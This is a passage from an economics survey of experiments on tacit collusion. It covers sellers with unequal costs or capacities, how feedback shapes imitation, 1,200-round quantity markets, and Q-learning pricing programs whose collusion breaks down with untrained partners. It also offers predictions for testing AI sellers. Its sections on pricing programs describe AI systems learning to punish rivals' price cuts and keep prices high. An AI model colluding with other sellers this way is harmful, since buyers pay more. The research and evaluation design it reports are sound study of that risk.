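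An equal split fails because the low-cost seller would earn more by competing. If the low-cost seller produces 40 and the high-cost seller 20, the high-cost seller gains nothing from cooperating. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, expect the high-cost seller to be harder to keep cooperating, since it has more to gain from undercutting and less to fear from retaliation. In this example, that depends on the split. When both sellers cut output in proportion, to 36 and 24, the low-cost seller must be more patient than the high-cost seller to keep cooperating. Mason (2018), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, draws the same conclusion from a similar model and expects the larger seller to press for more than its proportional share, which the smaller one will probably resist.

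Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.8 could sustain either of the middle splits. Coordination is therefore still possible in theory when costs are unequal, but sellers who can't talk no longer have an obvious split to aim for.

### Quantity markets with unequal costs

Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, tested a market almost exactly like this one. Their experiment had 19 pairs of low-cost sellers, 21 pairs of high-cost sellers and 25 mixed pairs, and each pair stayed together for at least 35 rounds. The mixed pairs cooperated less than the matched pairs and took longer to reach a stable pattern.

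Mason later reanalysed the low-cost pairs and the mixed pairs. The players in each pair sat in separate rooms and chose outputs from a printed payoff table, and a monitor carried their choices between the rooms on slips of paper. After round 35, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8. Demand and costs had the same proportions as in the example above, so the table gives Mason's estimates of long-run output in the example's units and the profits calculated from them.

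| Seller | Competitive output | Estimated output (standard error) | Competitive profit | Profit at estimated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost, facing a low-cost rival | 40 | 36.5 (1.2) | 1,600 | 1,715 |
| Low-cost, facing a high-cost rival | 45 | 41.5 (2.5) | 2,025 | 1,986 |
| High-cost, facing a low-cost rival | 30 | 30.6 (5.4) | 900 | 1,006 |

Low-cost sellers held back about 3.5 units whether their rival had low or high costs. Low-cost rivals did the same, while high-cost rivals produced roughly their competitive output and benefited from the higher price. The low-cost seller in a mixed pair earned slightly less than it would have by competing.

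Mason concludes that the small producer prevents cooperation. This is less certain than it sounds, because both estimates for the mixed pairs lie within one and a half standard errors of the competitive output. The evidence that equal pairs restrained output is stronger than the evidence about which seller kept unequal pairs from doing so. Mason suggests that people may dislike unequal earnings, which would lead the higher-earning seller to produce less and the lower-earning one to produce more, or that high-cost sellers may be less patient. The first explanation seems more likely, since a different payoff table should not change how patient a person is.

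In newer experiments, too, unequal costs undo coordination on quantities. Fischer and Normann, in *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, found that pairs with unequal costs essentially played the one-round equilibrium when they could not communicate. When they could, the high-cost sellers gained at the expense of the low-cost ones, which fits the fairness explanation. Argenton, Ivanova-Stenzel and Müller (2024), in *Cournot meets Bayes-Nash*, found the usual partial collusion between sellers with identical costs, but even a slight cost difference moved average outputs very close to the one-round prediction.

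### Unequal capacities

In these quantity markets, the sellers disagreed about the best joint outcome. Fonseca and Normann (2008) removed that disagreement in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion* and still found lower prices among unequal sellers than among equal ones.

As in their experiment on talk, 300 buyers will each pay up to 100 and production is free, but each seller now has a limited capacity, and total capacity is always 402 units. Buyers go to the cheapest seller first and move on when it runs out, so even the most expensive seller sells something. If all sellers charge the same price, they share the buyers in proportion to capacity. Every seller therefore prefers a common price of 100.

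Inequality weakens punishment in this market. When the capacities are 268 and 134, the large seller can earn 16,600 whatever its rival does, by charging 100 and serving the 166 buyers its rival has no room for. It earns 20,000 if both sellers charge 100, and 26,800 if it slightly undercuts that price. Its patience threshold is (26,800 − 20,000) / (26,800 − 16,600), or 0.67, compared with 0.50 when the two sellers are equal. The threshold is the same for every seller in the market and always equals the largest seller's share of total capacity.

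Fonseca and Normann ran six markets for each of four capacity distributions, with 60 participants in all. The markets lasted at least 30 rounds, and each further round then took place with probability 5/6. A single round has no equilibrium in fixed prices, so the table's benchmark is the average price when sellers randomise optimally. The observed averages exclude the first 10 rounds.

| Capacities | Patience threshold | Benchmark price | Price people reached | Price index |
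|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32 | 65 | 0.48 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 48 | 44 | −0.08 |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66 | 78 | 0.37 |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83 | 73 | −0.57 |

Equal sellers charged more than the benchmark, while unequal sellers charged less. Across all four markets, Fonseca and Normann estimate that inequality lowered the price by about 12 points (standard error 4.7) and that having two sellers instead of three raised it by about 20 (standard error 4.8). A merger of two of the three equal sellers would reduce the number of sellers to two and make them unequal, with capacities of 268 and 134. The price in that market was about 7 points higher than in the market with three equal sellers, a difference that could be due to chance.

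Patience alone can't explain these results, because the continuation probability of 5/6 exceeds every threshold in the table. The high prices among equal sellers don't look like a stable understanding either. All sellers in an equal market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never in two consecutive rounds. Nearly all of their prices could be a rational seller's choice in a single round. Among the unequal pairs, however, 90 of 516 prices were below 62, the lowest price that makes sense in a single round. A seller with 268 units earns more by charging 100 and serving the leftover buyers than by charging less than 62. The unequal sellers failed to coordinate, and sometimes undercut each other further than a seller who ignored future rounds would.

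### Price markets in which inequality does no harm

Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental Bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, found no sign that equal sellers were more prone to collude than unequal ones. If anything, unequal sellers coordinated on higher prices and earned more. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), which uses Q-learning programs to study how unequal sellers share profits, lists this experiment among those in which unequal sellers fail to collude tacitly, but Argenton and Müller report the reverse.

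The costs in their experiment were convex, meaning that each additional unit costs more to produce than the last, so undercutting a rival can reduce a seller's profit. Suppose ten buyers each want one unit, a seller must serve everyone who comes, and producing q units costs q². Two sellers who charge the same price p serve five buyers each and earn 5p − 25 each. A seller who undercuts slightly serves all ten and earns about 10p − 100, which is less whenever p is below 15. Any common price from 5 to 15 is therefore an equilibrium of a single round, and the sellers only need to choose the same one.

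If one seller's costs double, that seller loses money at any common price below 10, so only prices from 10 to 15 remain equilibria and the sellers have fewer to choose from. A similar effect may have helped Argenton and Müller's unequal pairs, although higher costs would raise prices to some extent in any market.

Argenton and Müller's earlier working paper, *Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs* (2009), compared sellers who knew each other's profits with sellers who did not. The information made no difference to equal sellers, but it helped unequal sellers settle faster and at higher prices. In quantity markets, by contrast, Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, found that knowing the rival's profits made equal sellers more cooperative and left the total output of unequal sellers unchanged, though the low-cost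 seller produced more of it. The difference makes sense if Argenton and Müller's sellers mainly needed to coordinate on a price. Knowing which prices are profitable for a rival helps with that, but it doesn't settle how sellers in a quantity market should divide a gain that each of them wants.

The effect of a cost difference also changes more gradually with its size in price markets than in quantity markets. Dugar and Mitra (2009), in *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition*, studied sellers of identical goods with constant but unequal costs. In theory, when the market lasts one round, the low-cost seller charges the rival's cost and takes every customer, however large the gap is. Across three markets with different gaps, prices exceeded that prediction by more when the gap was smaller. A Purdue dissertation, *Essays on pricing in experimental duopoly markets*, also reports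 that price-matching guarantees (promises to match any lower price) raised prices when costs were equal, but that their effect depended on the relative size of the gap when costs differed.

### Merger decisions and cartels

Davies and Olczak compared the laboratory results with two kinds of field evidence. The first was the European Commission's merger decisions from 1990 to 2004. They selected 25 mergers, covering 222 markets, in which the Commission had seriously considered tacit coordination and had intervened in at least one market. The Commission predicted coordination in 29 of these markets, nearly all of which had two large sellers of similar size. A statistical model using only the two largest market shares reproduced 79 per cent of the decisions. For example, if the largest firm had 45 per cent of the market, the model predicted that the Commission would be concerned about coordination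 only if the second-largest had more than 35 per cent.

This matches the laboratory pattern, but the two sources are not fully independent. The decisions show where the Commission expected coordination rather than where it happened, and its guidelines draw on the same theory that experimenters set out to test.

Prosecuted cartels look quite different. In 41 cases that the Commission won between 1990 and 2006, the cartels had about six members on average, and the members were often very unequal in size. Only five of the cartels had the structure that the Commission associated with tacit coordination. In one common type, the largest member had about half of the cartel's sales and the next largest had a fifth or less. Explicit agreements can evidently hold together groups that would struggle to coordinate tacitly, though not always easily. Mason notes that in 1982 Iran produced about twice its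 OPEC quota while Saudi Arabia, by far the larger producer, stayed below its own. Selection may exaggerate the contrast, because two equal firms that can keep prices high without talking have no need to risk an illegal cartel.

### Can the stronger seller lead?

Inequality might also help coordination by determining which seller sets its price first. If a large or low-cost seller announces a high price and its rival follows at a slightly lower one, both can earn more than if they set prices at the same time. Mason gives the example of U.S. Steel, which for decades promoted a scheme that let its smaller rivals gain market share.

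*Endogenous Price Leadership with Asymmetric Costs* (Fonseca, 2019) tested price leadership with pairs of sellers who had unequal costs, sold somewhat different goods and could choose when to set their prices. Theory favoured leadership by the low-cost seller, which would have raised both sellers' profits and reduced the gap between them. Low-cost sellers moved first more often, but the most common outcome was that both sellers set their prices at the same time. In Fonseca and Normann's capacity experiment, where nobody could move first within a round, the large seller did not keep its price high either. Its median price was 74, close to the small seller's 70, although one-round theory predicts 100 for the large seller. Price leadership is therefore possible between unequal human sellers, but they don't adopt it reliably, even when it would benefit both.

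### Unequal payoffs and unequal decision rules

In all of these experiments, the sellers differ in what they can earn. Experimenters recruit people from one population, often a single campus, and assign them different costs, capacities or products. People also differ in temperament, but those differences appear in the results as variation between groups. Separately trained AI models can differ in how they make decisions even when their costs and products are identical.

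Different decision rules can produce very unequal profits. Suppose two models in the logit market have the same cost of 1, but one habitually charges 2.50 and the other 1.70. The model charging 1.70 earns about 0.52 a round and the other about 0.05. Unlike a seller with high costs, the model charging 2.50 could remove its disadvantage by cutting its price. Whether it would do so depends on how it responds to its results, which a payoff table does not show.

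The laboratory results predict fairly clearly that, if AI sellers behave like people, giving one of them a lower cost or a better product will lower the collusion index, though a small difference may have little effect. Undercutting is profitable in the logit market, so the capacity experiment and the markets in which Horstmann gave one seller a better product are closer guides than Argenton and Müller's experiment. Both benchmarks for the index change with costs and products, so the evaluator must recalculate them for the unequal market.

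These experiments support no such prediction for sellers with different decision rules, because none of them sorted people by how they decide and then paired different types. Models from different developers might fail to settle on a common price, or a model that quickly matches every price cut might lead the others to stop cutting. To find out, an evaluator has to keep costs, products and capacities equal across sellers while changing which models are in the market.

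## What sellers can see: laboratory experiments on feedback and long play

A seller can punish a rival's price cut only if it finds out about the cut. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to collusion. The patience threshold also rises when a rival may fail to notice a deviation. If Stigler was right, publishing each firm's prices or output helps sellers keep prices high. In 1997 Fernando Vega-Redondo gave a reason to expect the opposite. Sellers who see what each rival earns may copy the most successful one, and in a quantity market this drives the price down to cost.

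Competition authorities have disagreed about this too. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, report that the European Commission regarded publishing firm-level data as anti-competitive. But the Danish Competition Council published individual firms' transaction prices in some industries to make those markets more transparent. After it did this for concrete in October 1993, concrete prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent. The rise fits Stigler's argument, though it is a single case. Published prices help a firm detect a rival's discount, but they don't show which rival earns the most.

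### Why copying the top earner raises output

The table uses the two-seller example again, where the price equals 120 minus total output. Sellers A and B start at the competitive benchmark. A sometimes tries a higher output, and B copies whoever earned more in the last round.

| Step | Output, A / B | Price | Profit, A | Profit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at the competitive output | 40 / 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
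| A produces more | 45 / 40 | 35 | 1,575 | 1,400 |
| B copies A | 45 / 45 | 30 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| A produces more again | 50 / 45 | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 |
| B copies A | 50 / 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A's first move is a mistake because it lowers A's profit by 25. But it lowers B's profit by 200, so A now looks like the seller to copy. Both sellers get the same price, and as long as that price is above cost, whoever sells more earns more. A seller who copies the top earner overlooks that extra output lowers the price for everyone.

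The process stops when both produce 60 units and the price equals cost, which is zero. If A then cuts back to 55, A earns 275 and B earns 300. Both earn more than before, but B earns more than A, so A copies B and returns to 60. Vega-Redondo proved that sellers who copy the top earner and very occasionally choose at random will spend almost all their time at the output where price equals cost.

Output this high does not prove that sellers are copying. Huck and colleagues show that sellers who try to earn more than their rivals, rather than as much as possible, reach the same output. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) tested imitation in a standard quantity market and found players "rather reluctant to imitate".

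Copying also lowers prices in the logit market, though not all the way to cost. Each seller's profit there is (p − 1) × exp((2 − p)/0.25) divided by a sum that is the same for everyone, so the ranking of sellers depends only on the numerator, which is highest at a price of 1.25. A seller who charges 1.25 therefore earns more than a rival who charges anything else, and copying leads to 1.25 with any number of sellers. That price is 0.22 below the competitive price with two sellers and 0.08 below it with four. With two sellers, each earns about 0.12 a round, compared with 0.22 at the competitive price.

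### Experiments that change the feedback

In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1997, final version 1999), Huck, Normann and Oechssler varied both what sellers knew about the market and what they saw of each other. They put 120 people, mostly students, in four-seller quantity markets in Berlin for 40 rounds, with six markets in each of five conditions. The price was 100 minus total output and each unit cost 1, so total output is 49.5 at the monopoly benchmark, 79.2 at the competitive benchmark and 99 when price equals cost. In each round after the first, every seller had a one-in-three chance of having to repeat its previous output, because the theories under test assume that sellers do not all adjust at once.

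| Knowledge of the market | Feedback after each round | Total output, last 35 rounds | Total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Own profit, price, rivals' total output | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Demand and costs | The same, plus each rival's output and profit | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| None | Own profit only | 102.1 | 93.6 |
| Sellers are alike, conditions are constant, more output lowers the price | Own profit, each rival's output and profit | 105.1 | 96.4 |
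| None | Own profit, each rival's output and profit | 146.7 | 138.9 |

The top two rows give the cleanest comparison because the sellers in both had the same knowledge of demand and costs. Seeing each rival's output and profit raised total output from near the competitive benchmark to more than halfway towards the level at which price equals cost. The price in the last 20 rounds was about 8, compared with about 17 when sellers lacked that information.

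The gap between the two conditions in which sellers knew nothing about the market is larger but harder to interpret. Sellers who saw their rivals but knew nothing about demand lost money in nearly every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that some had not understood the situation, so they added the condition in the fourth row. Its average excludes one group with very erratic output.

Of the 24 sellers with full information, 16 adjusted their output at least partly towards the most profitable response to their rivals, while only six adjusted towards the top earner's output. Huck and colleagues think these six imitators may account for the higher output. A minority could affect the whole market because an imitator reacts to any rival who expands, and the other sellers then face a lower price.

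Their 2000 experiment repeated the comparison with prices as well as quantities. The 96 participants sold similar but not identical goods in four-seller markets, again for 40 rounds with six markets in each condition. They all knew demand and costs and had an on-screen calculator that could find the best response. Half of the sellers saw only their rivals' average choice, and the others also saw each rival's choice and profit. The last two columns of the table give average prices over the last 20 rounds.

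| What sellers chose | Monopoly price | Competitive price | Price if all copy the top earner | Price with average shown | Price with each rival shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 151 | 76.5 | 31.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 |
| Prices | 151 | 39.3 | 31.8 | 45.2 | 41.3 |

In the quantity markets, the extra information lowered the price by 24, and every market that had it produced more than every market without it. In the price markets, it lowered the price by only 4, which could be chance. Huck and colleagues found this difference puzzling, but part of the explanation may be that copying could not lower the price as far in the price markets. The distance between the competitive price and the copying price is 45 in the quantity markets and 7 in the price markets, and the price fell by about half that distance in both. Average prices also varied by about 5 from one price market to another,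 so a drop of 4 would be easy to miss with six markets per condition.

No group came close to the monopoly price, with or without the extra information, but this is weak evidence against Stigler. Demand never fluctuated, so a seller who saw only the average could still tell that someone had cut a price, and no cut was really secret. With four sellers and 40 rounds, there was also little coordination that better detection could have protected.

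All of these comparisons reveal rivals' choices and rivals' profits together. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, give some reason to think that the two can have opposite effects. They ran three-seller quantity markets with three kinds of feedback, each chosen to favour a different learning rule:

- Sellers who copy the top earner need to know each rival's profit, and in theory they end up where price equals cost.
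- Sellers can instead follow an "exemplary" rival, the one whose output would earn everyone the most if all adopted it. They only need to see individual outputs, and in theory they reach the monopoly output.
- Sellers who predict their rivals' next output and choose the best response can manage with the total, and in theory they reach the competitive benchmark.

The results largely matched these predictions. Sellers can therefore treat a rival's choices as an example to follow and its earnings as a reason to compete harder.

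### Twelve hundred rounds

Most earlier experiments of this kind lasted about 50 rounds, and researchers generally regarded behaviour at the end as settled. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013; final version 2015) ran quantity markets for 1,200 rounds by cutting each round to four seconds. Players clicked on a graph to set their output, and coloured dots showed what every seller had produced and earned in the previous round. If a player did nothing, their output stayed the same.

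The 72 students in Santa Cruz played in markets of two or three sellers and met new rivals after rounds 400 and 800. They knew nothing about demand or costs. The price was 120 divided by total output, and each unit cost 10 to produce. Since buyers always spent 120 in total, the sellers' joint profit was highest when each produced the minimum of 0.1 units. The temptation to cheat was strong. When both sellers in a market of two produced the minimum, either could raise its profit for a round from 69 to 109 by producing more.

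In *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment with the same title, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated the design in Heidelberg with six markets of two sellers and six of four. They kept the four-second rounds and the display, but the groups stayed together throughout. They also returned to a straight-line demand curve, with price equal to 100 minus total output and a cost of 1. Quantities in the table are averages per seller.

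| | Santa Cruz, 2 sellers | Santa Cruz, 3 sellers | Heidelberg, 2 sellers | Heidelberg, 4 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output where price equals cost | 6 | 4 | 49.5 | 24.8 |
| Competitive output | 3 | 2.67 | 33 | 19.8 |
| Monopoly output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.22 | 3.07 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| Rounds 1–400 | 2.95 | 2.80 | 34.8 | 25.6 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 1.54 | 2.60 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
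| Rounds 801–1,200 | 1.34 | 2.01 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Collusion index, rounds 801–1,200 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −0.77 |

Markets of every size began above the competitive output and then cut back. In Santa Cruz, output in the two-seller markets started to fall after about 50 rounds and passed the competitive level without pausing. In the final 400 rounds their median output was 0.28, so the typical pair colluded almost fully, while a few competitive pairs raised the average. Three of the six Heidelberg pairs sustained the monopoly output, and the other three settled near the competitive one.

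Groups of three in Santa Cruz reduced output more slowly and varied more, but they too ended well below the competitive output, where price equals cost. In Heidelberg, none of the six groups of four became permanently collusive. Three stayed near the competitive output. One came close to the monopoly output around round 800 and later returned to the competitive level. Average output stopped falling after about 600 rounds, when it was still above the competitive level.

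Oechssler and colleagues conclude that "four remain many" even with 1,200 rounds. Three of the twelve markets were collusive, and all three were pairs. This count alone is weak evidence, because it would happen by chance about one time in eleven if the number of sellers made no difference. The average outputs are stronger evidence, since pairs ended below their competitive benchmark and groups of four above theirs. The result also makes it less likely that the length of play explains why Horstmann's groups of four kept 39 per cent of the extra profit in price markets after only 60 rounds.

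Fifty rounds took under four minutes in Santa Cruz and more than an hour in earlier experiments, yet people behaved much the same after fifty rounds. Their behaviour apparently depended much more on how many rounds they had played than on how long they had to think.

### Which learning rule explains the turn?

Friedman and colleagues estimated how three influences affected players' changes in output from one round to the next. The first was the highest output in the market, which is also the top earner's output as long as the price is above cost. The second was the rivals' average output, and the third was the trial-and-error rule, under which a seller reverses direction whenever its profit falls. The first two rows of the table show what share of the gap between their own output and the highest or average output players closed in one round. The third row gives the size of the trial-and-error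 step in units of output.

| Influence | 2 sellers, first 50 rounds | 2 sellers, last 50 rounds | 3 sellers, first 50 rounds | 3 sellers, last 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Rivals' average output | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Trial and error | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

By these estimates, a player in a market of two initially closed about 60 per cent of the gap to a rival who produced more, but only 1 per cent of the gap to a rival who produced less. By the end, players also reduced their output towards that of a lower-producing rival, closing 32 per cent of the gap, compared with 42 per cent when the rival produced more.

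This small change reverses the process in the earlier example. Suppose both sellers produce 60 units, the price is zero, and A cuts back to 50. A earns 500 and B earns 600. B would stay at 60 if it copied the top earner, but it matches A instead, and both then earn 1,000. Trial and error now favours further cuts, and the two continue down to 30 units each. If A later cheats by producing 45, it earns 2,025 for one round. B then matches, both earn 1,350, and A has a reason to return to 30. Matching punishes cheating and rewards a return to cooperation, even though neither seller has worked out a best response. The sellers need both rules, because matching alone would keep them at any output they happened to share.

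Players' behaviour after a deviation fits this account. When someone broke a collusive spell, the market almost always went through a competitive phase before collusion resumed. In two-player markets, the average collusive spell lengthened from 24 rounds in the first 400 rounds to 174 rounds in the last 400, and the time spent outside collusion after a deviation fell from 68 rounds to 14.

Players cooperated even though most seemed to know they could gain by cheating. In a paid quiz at the end of some sessions, 21 of 24 students recognised that a seller could gain by producing more when its rivals held back. Collusion also tended to collapse in the last few rounds before a change of rivals, when little time was left for punishment. Yet all 24 students wrongly believed that producing more would also be profitable against rivals at the competitive output, so they could sustain cooperation without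 understanding the one-round equilibrium.

The estimates describe how players changed their rule better than they explain why. Friedman and colleagues suggest that players became dissatisfied with low profits, and note that in some markets one player led by cutting output alone. They also simulated sellers who followed the estimated rules. With the late rules, the median output in two-seller markets was 0.37, close to the 0.28 that people chose. But they had adjusted the rate of random choices to fit the data and imposed the change of rule on the simulation.

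Trial and error alone is an unlikely explanation, at least for larger groups. In a 1997 simulation by Huck and colleagues, four sellers who used trial and error with occasional random steps averaged about 14.4 units each, not far above the monopoly output of 12.4. People who saw only their own profit, and so could use little besides trial and error, averaged about 23 units in the last 20 of their 40 rounds.

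Matching is probably weaker in groups of four as well. If one of two sellers cuts output by 3 units, its rival sees a drop of 3, but in a group of four each rival sees the average output of the other three fall by only 1. The seller who cuts first gives up the same amount of output but gets a smaller response.

### Predictions for AI sellers

If AI sellers respond to feedback as people do, showing them their rivals' profits should lower prices. In the logit market, prices should move towards 1.25, so the effect should be easier to detect with two sellers than with four. A model that knows the demand formula and that all costs are equal can calculate its rivals' profits from their prices. Displaying the profits would then give it no new information, and any change in its prices would have to come from the display drawing its attention to relative earnings.

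Showing rivals' prices without their profits should help two sellers coordinate, because each can match the other and detect a cut. This prediction is less certain, because the long experiments always showed sellers everything and nobody knows whether those pairs would have colluded without seeing each other's choices. An evaluator can easily hide rivals' prices from a language model, but must also consider whether the model can infer them from its own sales. In a two-seller logit market without random demand, a seller who knows the demand formula can work out its rival's price exactly.

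Human sellers tend to compete at first. After roughly 50 to 100 rounds, pairs of sellers shift to high prices, but groups of four do not. A test of 40 rounds would end before this shift, and an average over a long run could hide it. The Heidelberg pairs averaged 31.2 units over all 1,200 rounds, close to the competitive output of 33, although half of them had learned to sustain the monopoly output. An evaluator should therefore report prices separately for successive stages of a run.

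Software can easily play thousands of rounds, but it may not learn from them as people did. A Q-learning program updates its estimates after each round. A language model's weights normally stay the same while it plays, so it can learn only from the record of earlier rounds in its input. If that record covers just the last few rounds, the model may have no more to learn from in round 1,000 than in round 50. The students in Santa Cruz also colluded sooner with each new set of rivals. A model that starts every market with an empty record could not learn to do this.

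## Pricing programs trained together, then matched with strangers

The Heidelberg pairs kept the same rival for all 1,200 rounds, so nobody knows whether those who learned to collude could have done it with someone else. Researchers can test this on pricing programs by training them in pairs and then swapping partners. This compares self-play, where the sellers in a market are copies of one program or were trained together, with cross-play, where they were trained separately. Most simulations of algorithmic collusion use self-play, but two shops that buy pricing assistants from different vendors are in cross-play.

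### How a Q-learning program sets prices

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. In the logit market of Calvano and colleagues, a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged in the previous round. With 15 allowed prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit the seller will earn if it charges that price now and the price with the highest estimate in every later round.

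After each round, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate. A common choice is 0.15, with a discount factor δ of 0.95.

Suppose the only allowed prices are the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The initial estimates assume that the rival picks at random, which makes them 5.91 for charging 1.47 and 4.55 for charging 1.92 in every situation. Both sellers charged 1.92 in the last round and now happen to do so again, earning 0.34 each. The best estimate in the new situation is still 5.91, so the estimate for 1.92 becomes

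0.85 × 4.55 + 0.15 × (0.34 + 0.95 × 5.91) = 4.76.

The value for 1.92 has risen but is still lower than the value for 1.47. If nothing else in the table changed, it would take 22 such rounds for 1.92 to have the highest value.

A program would never collect those 22 rounds if it always chose the price that looked best, so it must experiment. In round t, it picks a price at random with probability exp(−βt). With β at 0.000004, two thirds of its choices are still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2 per cent after a million. Its rival is learning in the same way, so each program is estimating profits in a market that keeps changing. No general theorem guarantees that their pricing will stabilise.

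### What pairs learned in self-play

In practice, the programs nearly always settled on stable pricing strategies. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 markets for each combination of settings and stopped a run once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. At their main settings, the average collusion index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. People in Horstmann's price markets had scored 0.81, 0.61 and 0.39 for the same numbers of sellers.

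The programs' index falls as more sellers join, as it does for people, but part of the fall may come from poorer learning. The table grows to about 50,000 cells with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four, so each cell gets fewer visits from the same amount of experimentation. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers experiment more, the index rose to about 0.75.

Unequal costs mattered less than the laboratory results suggest. Halving one seller's cost lowered the index from 0.85 to 0.76, and the seller with the higher cost got a disproportionate share of the gains.

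To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of programs had settled and then forced one to undercut the other for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically responded with about 1.54. Both then raised their prices, usually returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

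Programs also charged less when the threat of retaliation was a weaker deterrent. With δ at 0.35, the index was only 0.16, and programs with no memory of past prices scored little more than the 0.12 that rounding up to the next allowed price can produce. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts and then resume cooperation.

They also recognised that firms would probably train such programs in a simulation, then use them against rivals they had not trained with. When they swapped partners between settled pairs and let the programs keep learning without experimentation, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. They described coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". The index then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

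### Matching sellers across pairs

The programs in that test were still learning, so the results reflected both their original training and what they learned from the new partner. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, separated the two. They trained pairs of Q-learning programs in the same logit market, with 20 allowed prices and eight cost levels between 1.0 and 1.7, using 250 runs at each level. Product quality always exceeded cost by 1, so at every cost level the competitive profit was about 0.22 a round and the monopoly profit about 0.34.

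Once the pairs had settled, the researchers took one seller from each of two runs that differed only in their random numbers. They put these two in a new market with random opening prices. They switched off learning and experimentation, so each program kept its finished table. Demand and costs were the same as in training.

The programs had an average collusion index of 0.70 to 0.87 with their training partners, depending on the cost level, equivalent to profits of about 0.30 to 0.32 a round. When they were matched with strangers, profits fell to roughly the competitive level of 0.22. Profits averaged that over the first 1,000 rounds and stayed there when Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs play until their prices settled.

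The price list alone does not explain the high profits in training. At the lowest cost, most allowed prices were above the competitive price, so even random choices would have earned more than the competitive profit. But trained pairs still reached an index of 0.73 at the highest cost, where most allowed prices were below the competitive price and random choices would have earned less than the competitive profit.

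Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,024 trained pairs and 2,000 random matches between them. The average price fell from about 1.78 in the trained pairs to 1.53 in the random matches. Programs that had learned the same price in separate runs did no better together than other random matches.

| Experiment | Index | With training partner | With stranger, learning off | With stranger, learning on |
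|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Profit | 0.85 | not run | about 0.20 at first, then a recovery |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Profit | 0.70 to 0.87 | about 0 | above 0 at first, then fairly high |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Price | 0.67 | 0.13 | not run |

The results in the table are more similar than they look. If two sellers both charged 1.53, their profit index would be about 0.22, near the low point that Calvano and colleagues observed. In all three experiments, programs that charged well above the competitive price with a familiar partner lost most or all of that gain with a new one.

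Eschenbaum and colleagues also matched programs that had trained at different cost levels. The index fell by 72 per cent on average, less than it did between sellers with equal costs. But where the costs were far apart, the remaining profit went mainly to the low-cost seller, so it is little evidence of better coordination.

When the programs could keep updating their tables, coordination returned without any new experimentation. But Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that firms could rely on this, because the recovery takes so long. Even 10,000 rounds would last more than a year at one price change an hour, and the firms would lose real profits to the programs' mistakes in the meantime. By the time prices have recovered, the sellers have also had thousands of rounds together, so the recovered price is again a result about self-play rather than about play between strangers.

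### Why a strategy works with only one partner

Programs matched with strangers can run into trouble when prices leave the usual path. Suppose the programs in one pair respond to an undercut by charging 1.50 for one round and then returning to 1.80. Those in another pair also drop to 1.50 but charge 1.60 for a round before returning to 1.80. Each routine works when both sellers follow it. If a program from the first pair meets one from the second and both charge 1.50, the next prices are 1.80 and 1.60. The first program treats this as an undercut and drops back to 1.50. The second never encountered this combination while recovering with its old partner, so its response could be almost anything. If it also drops to 1.50, the two repeat the cycle and never charge 1.80 together.

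Eschenbaum and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in the programs' tables. They took two pairs that had settled on the same high price and traced where every possible combination of prices would lead. One pair returned to the high price from any starting point, while the other could end up at several prices. When they matched a seller from each pair, the new pair also had several possible end points, but none was the high price both sellers had learned.

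A machine-learning program overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Here, the pricing programs overfit to the peculiarities of their training partners. The problem of coordinating with a new partner without further training together is called zero-shot coordination.

A simpler game shows why training together does not prepare programs to coordinate with strangers. Two programs earn a reward if they press the same one of ten identical buttons. A pair that trains together will settle on one button, perhaps the seventh, and succeed every time, while another pair may settle on the third. If training picks each button equally often, programs from different pairs will match one time in ten. If one button were red, strangers could use it as a focal point, but a pair in training has no reason to prefer it because any shared choice earns the same reward.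 In 2020 Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called "other-play", which relabels equivalent options so that a program cannot rely on arbitrary choices shared with its partner.

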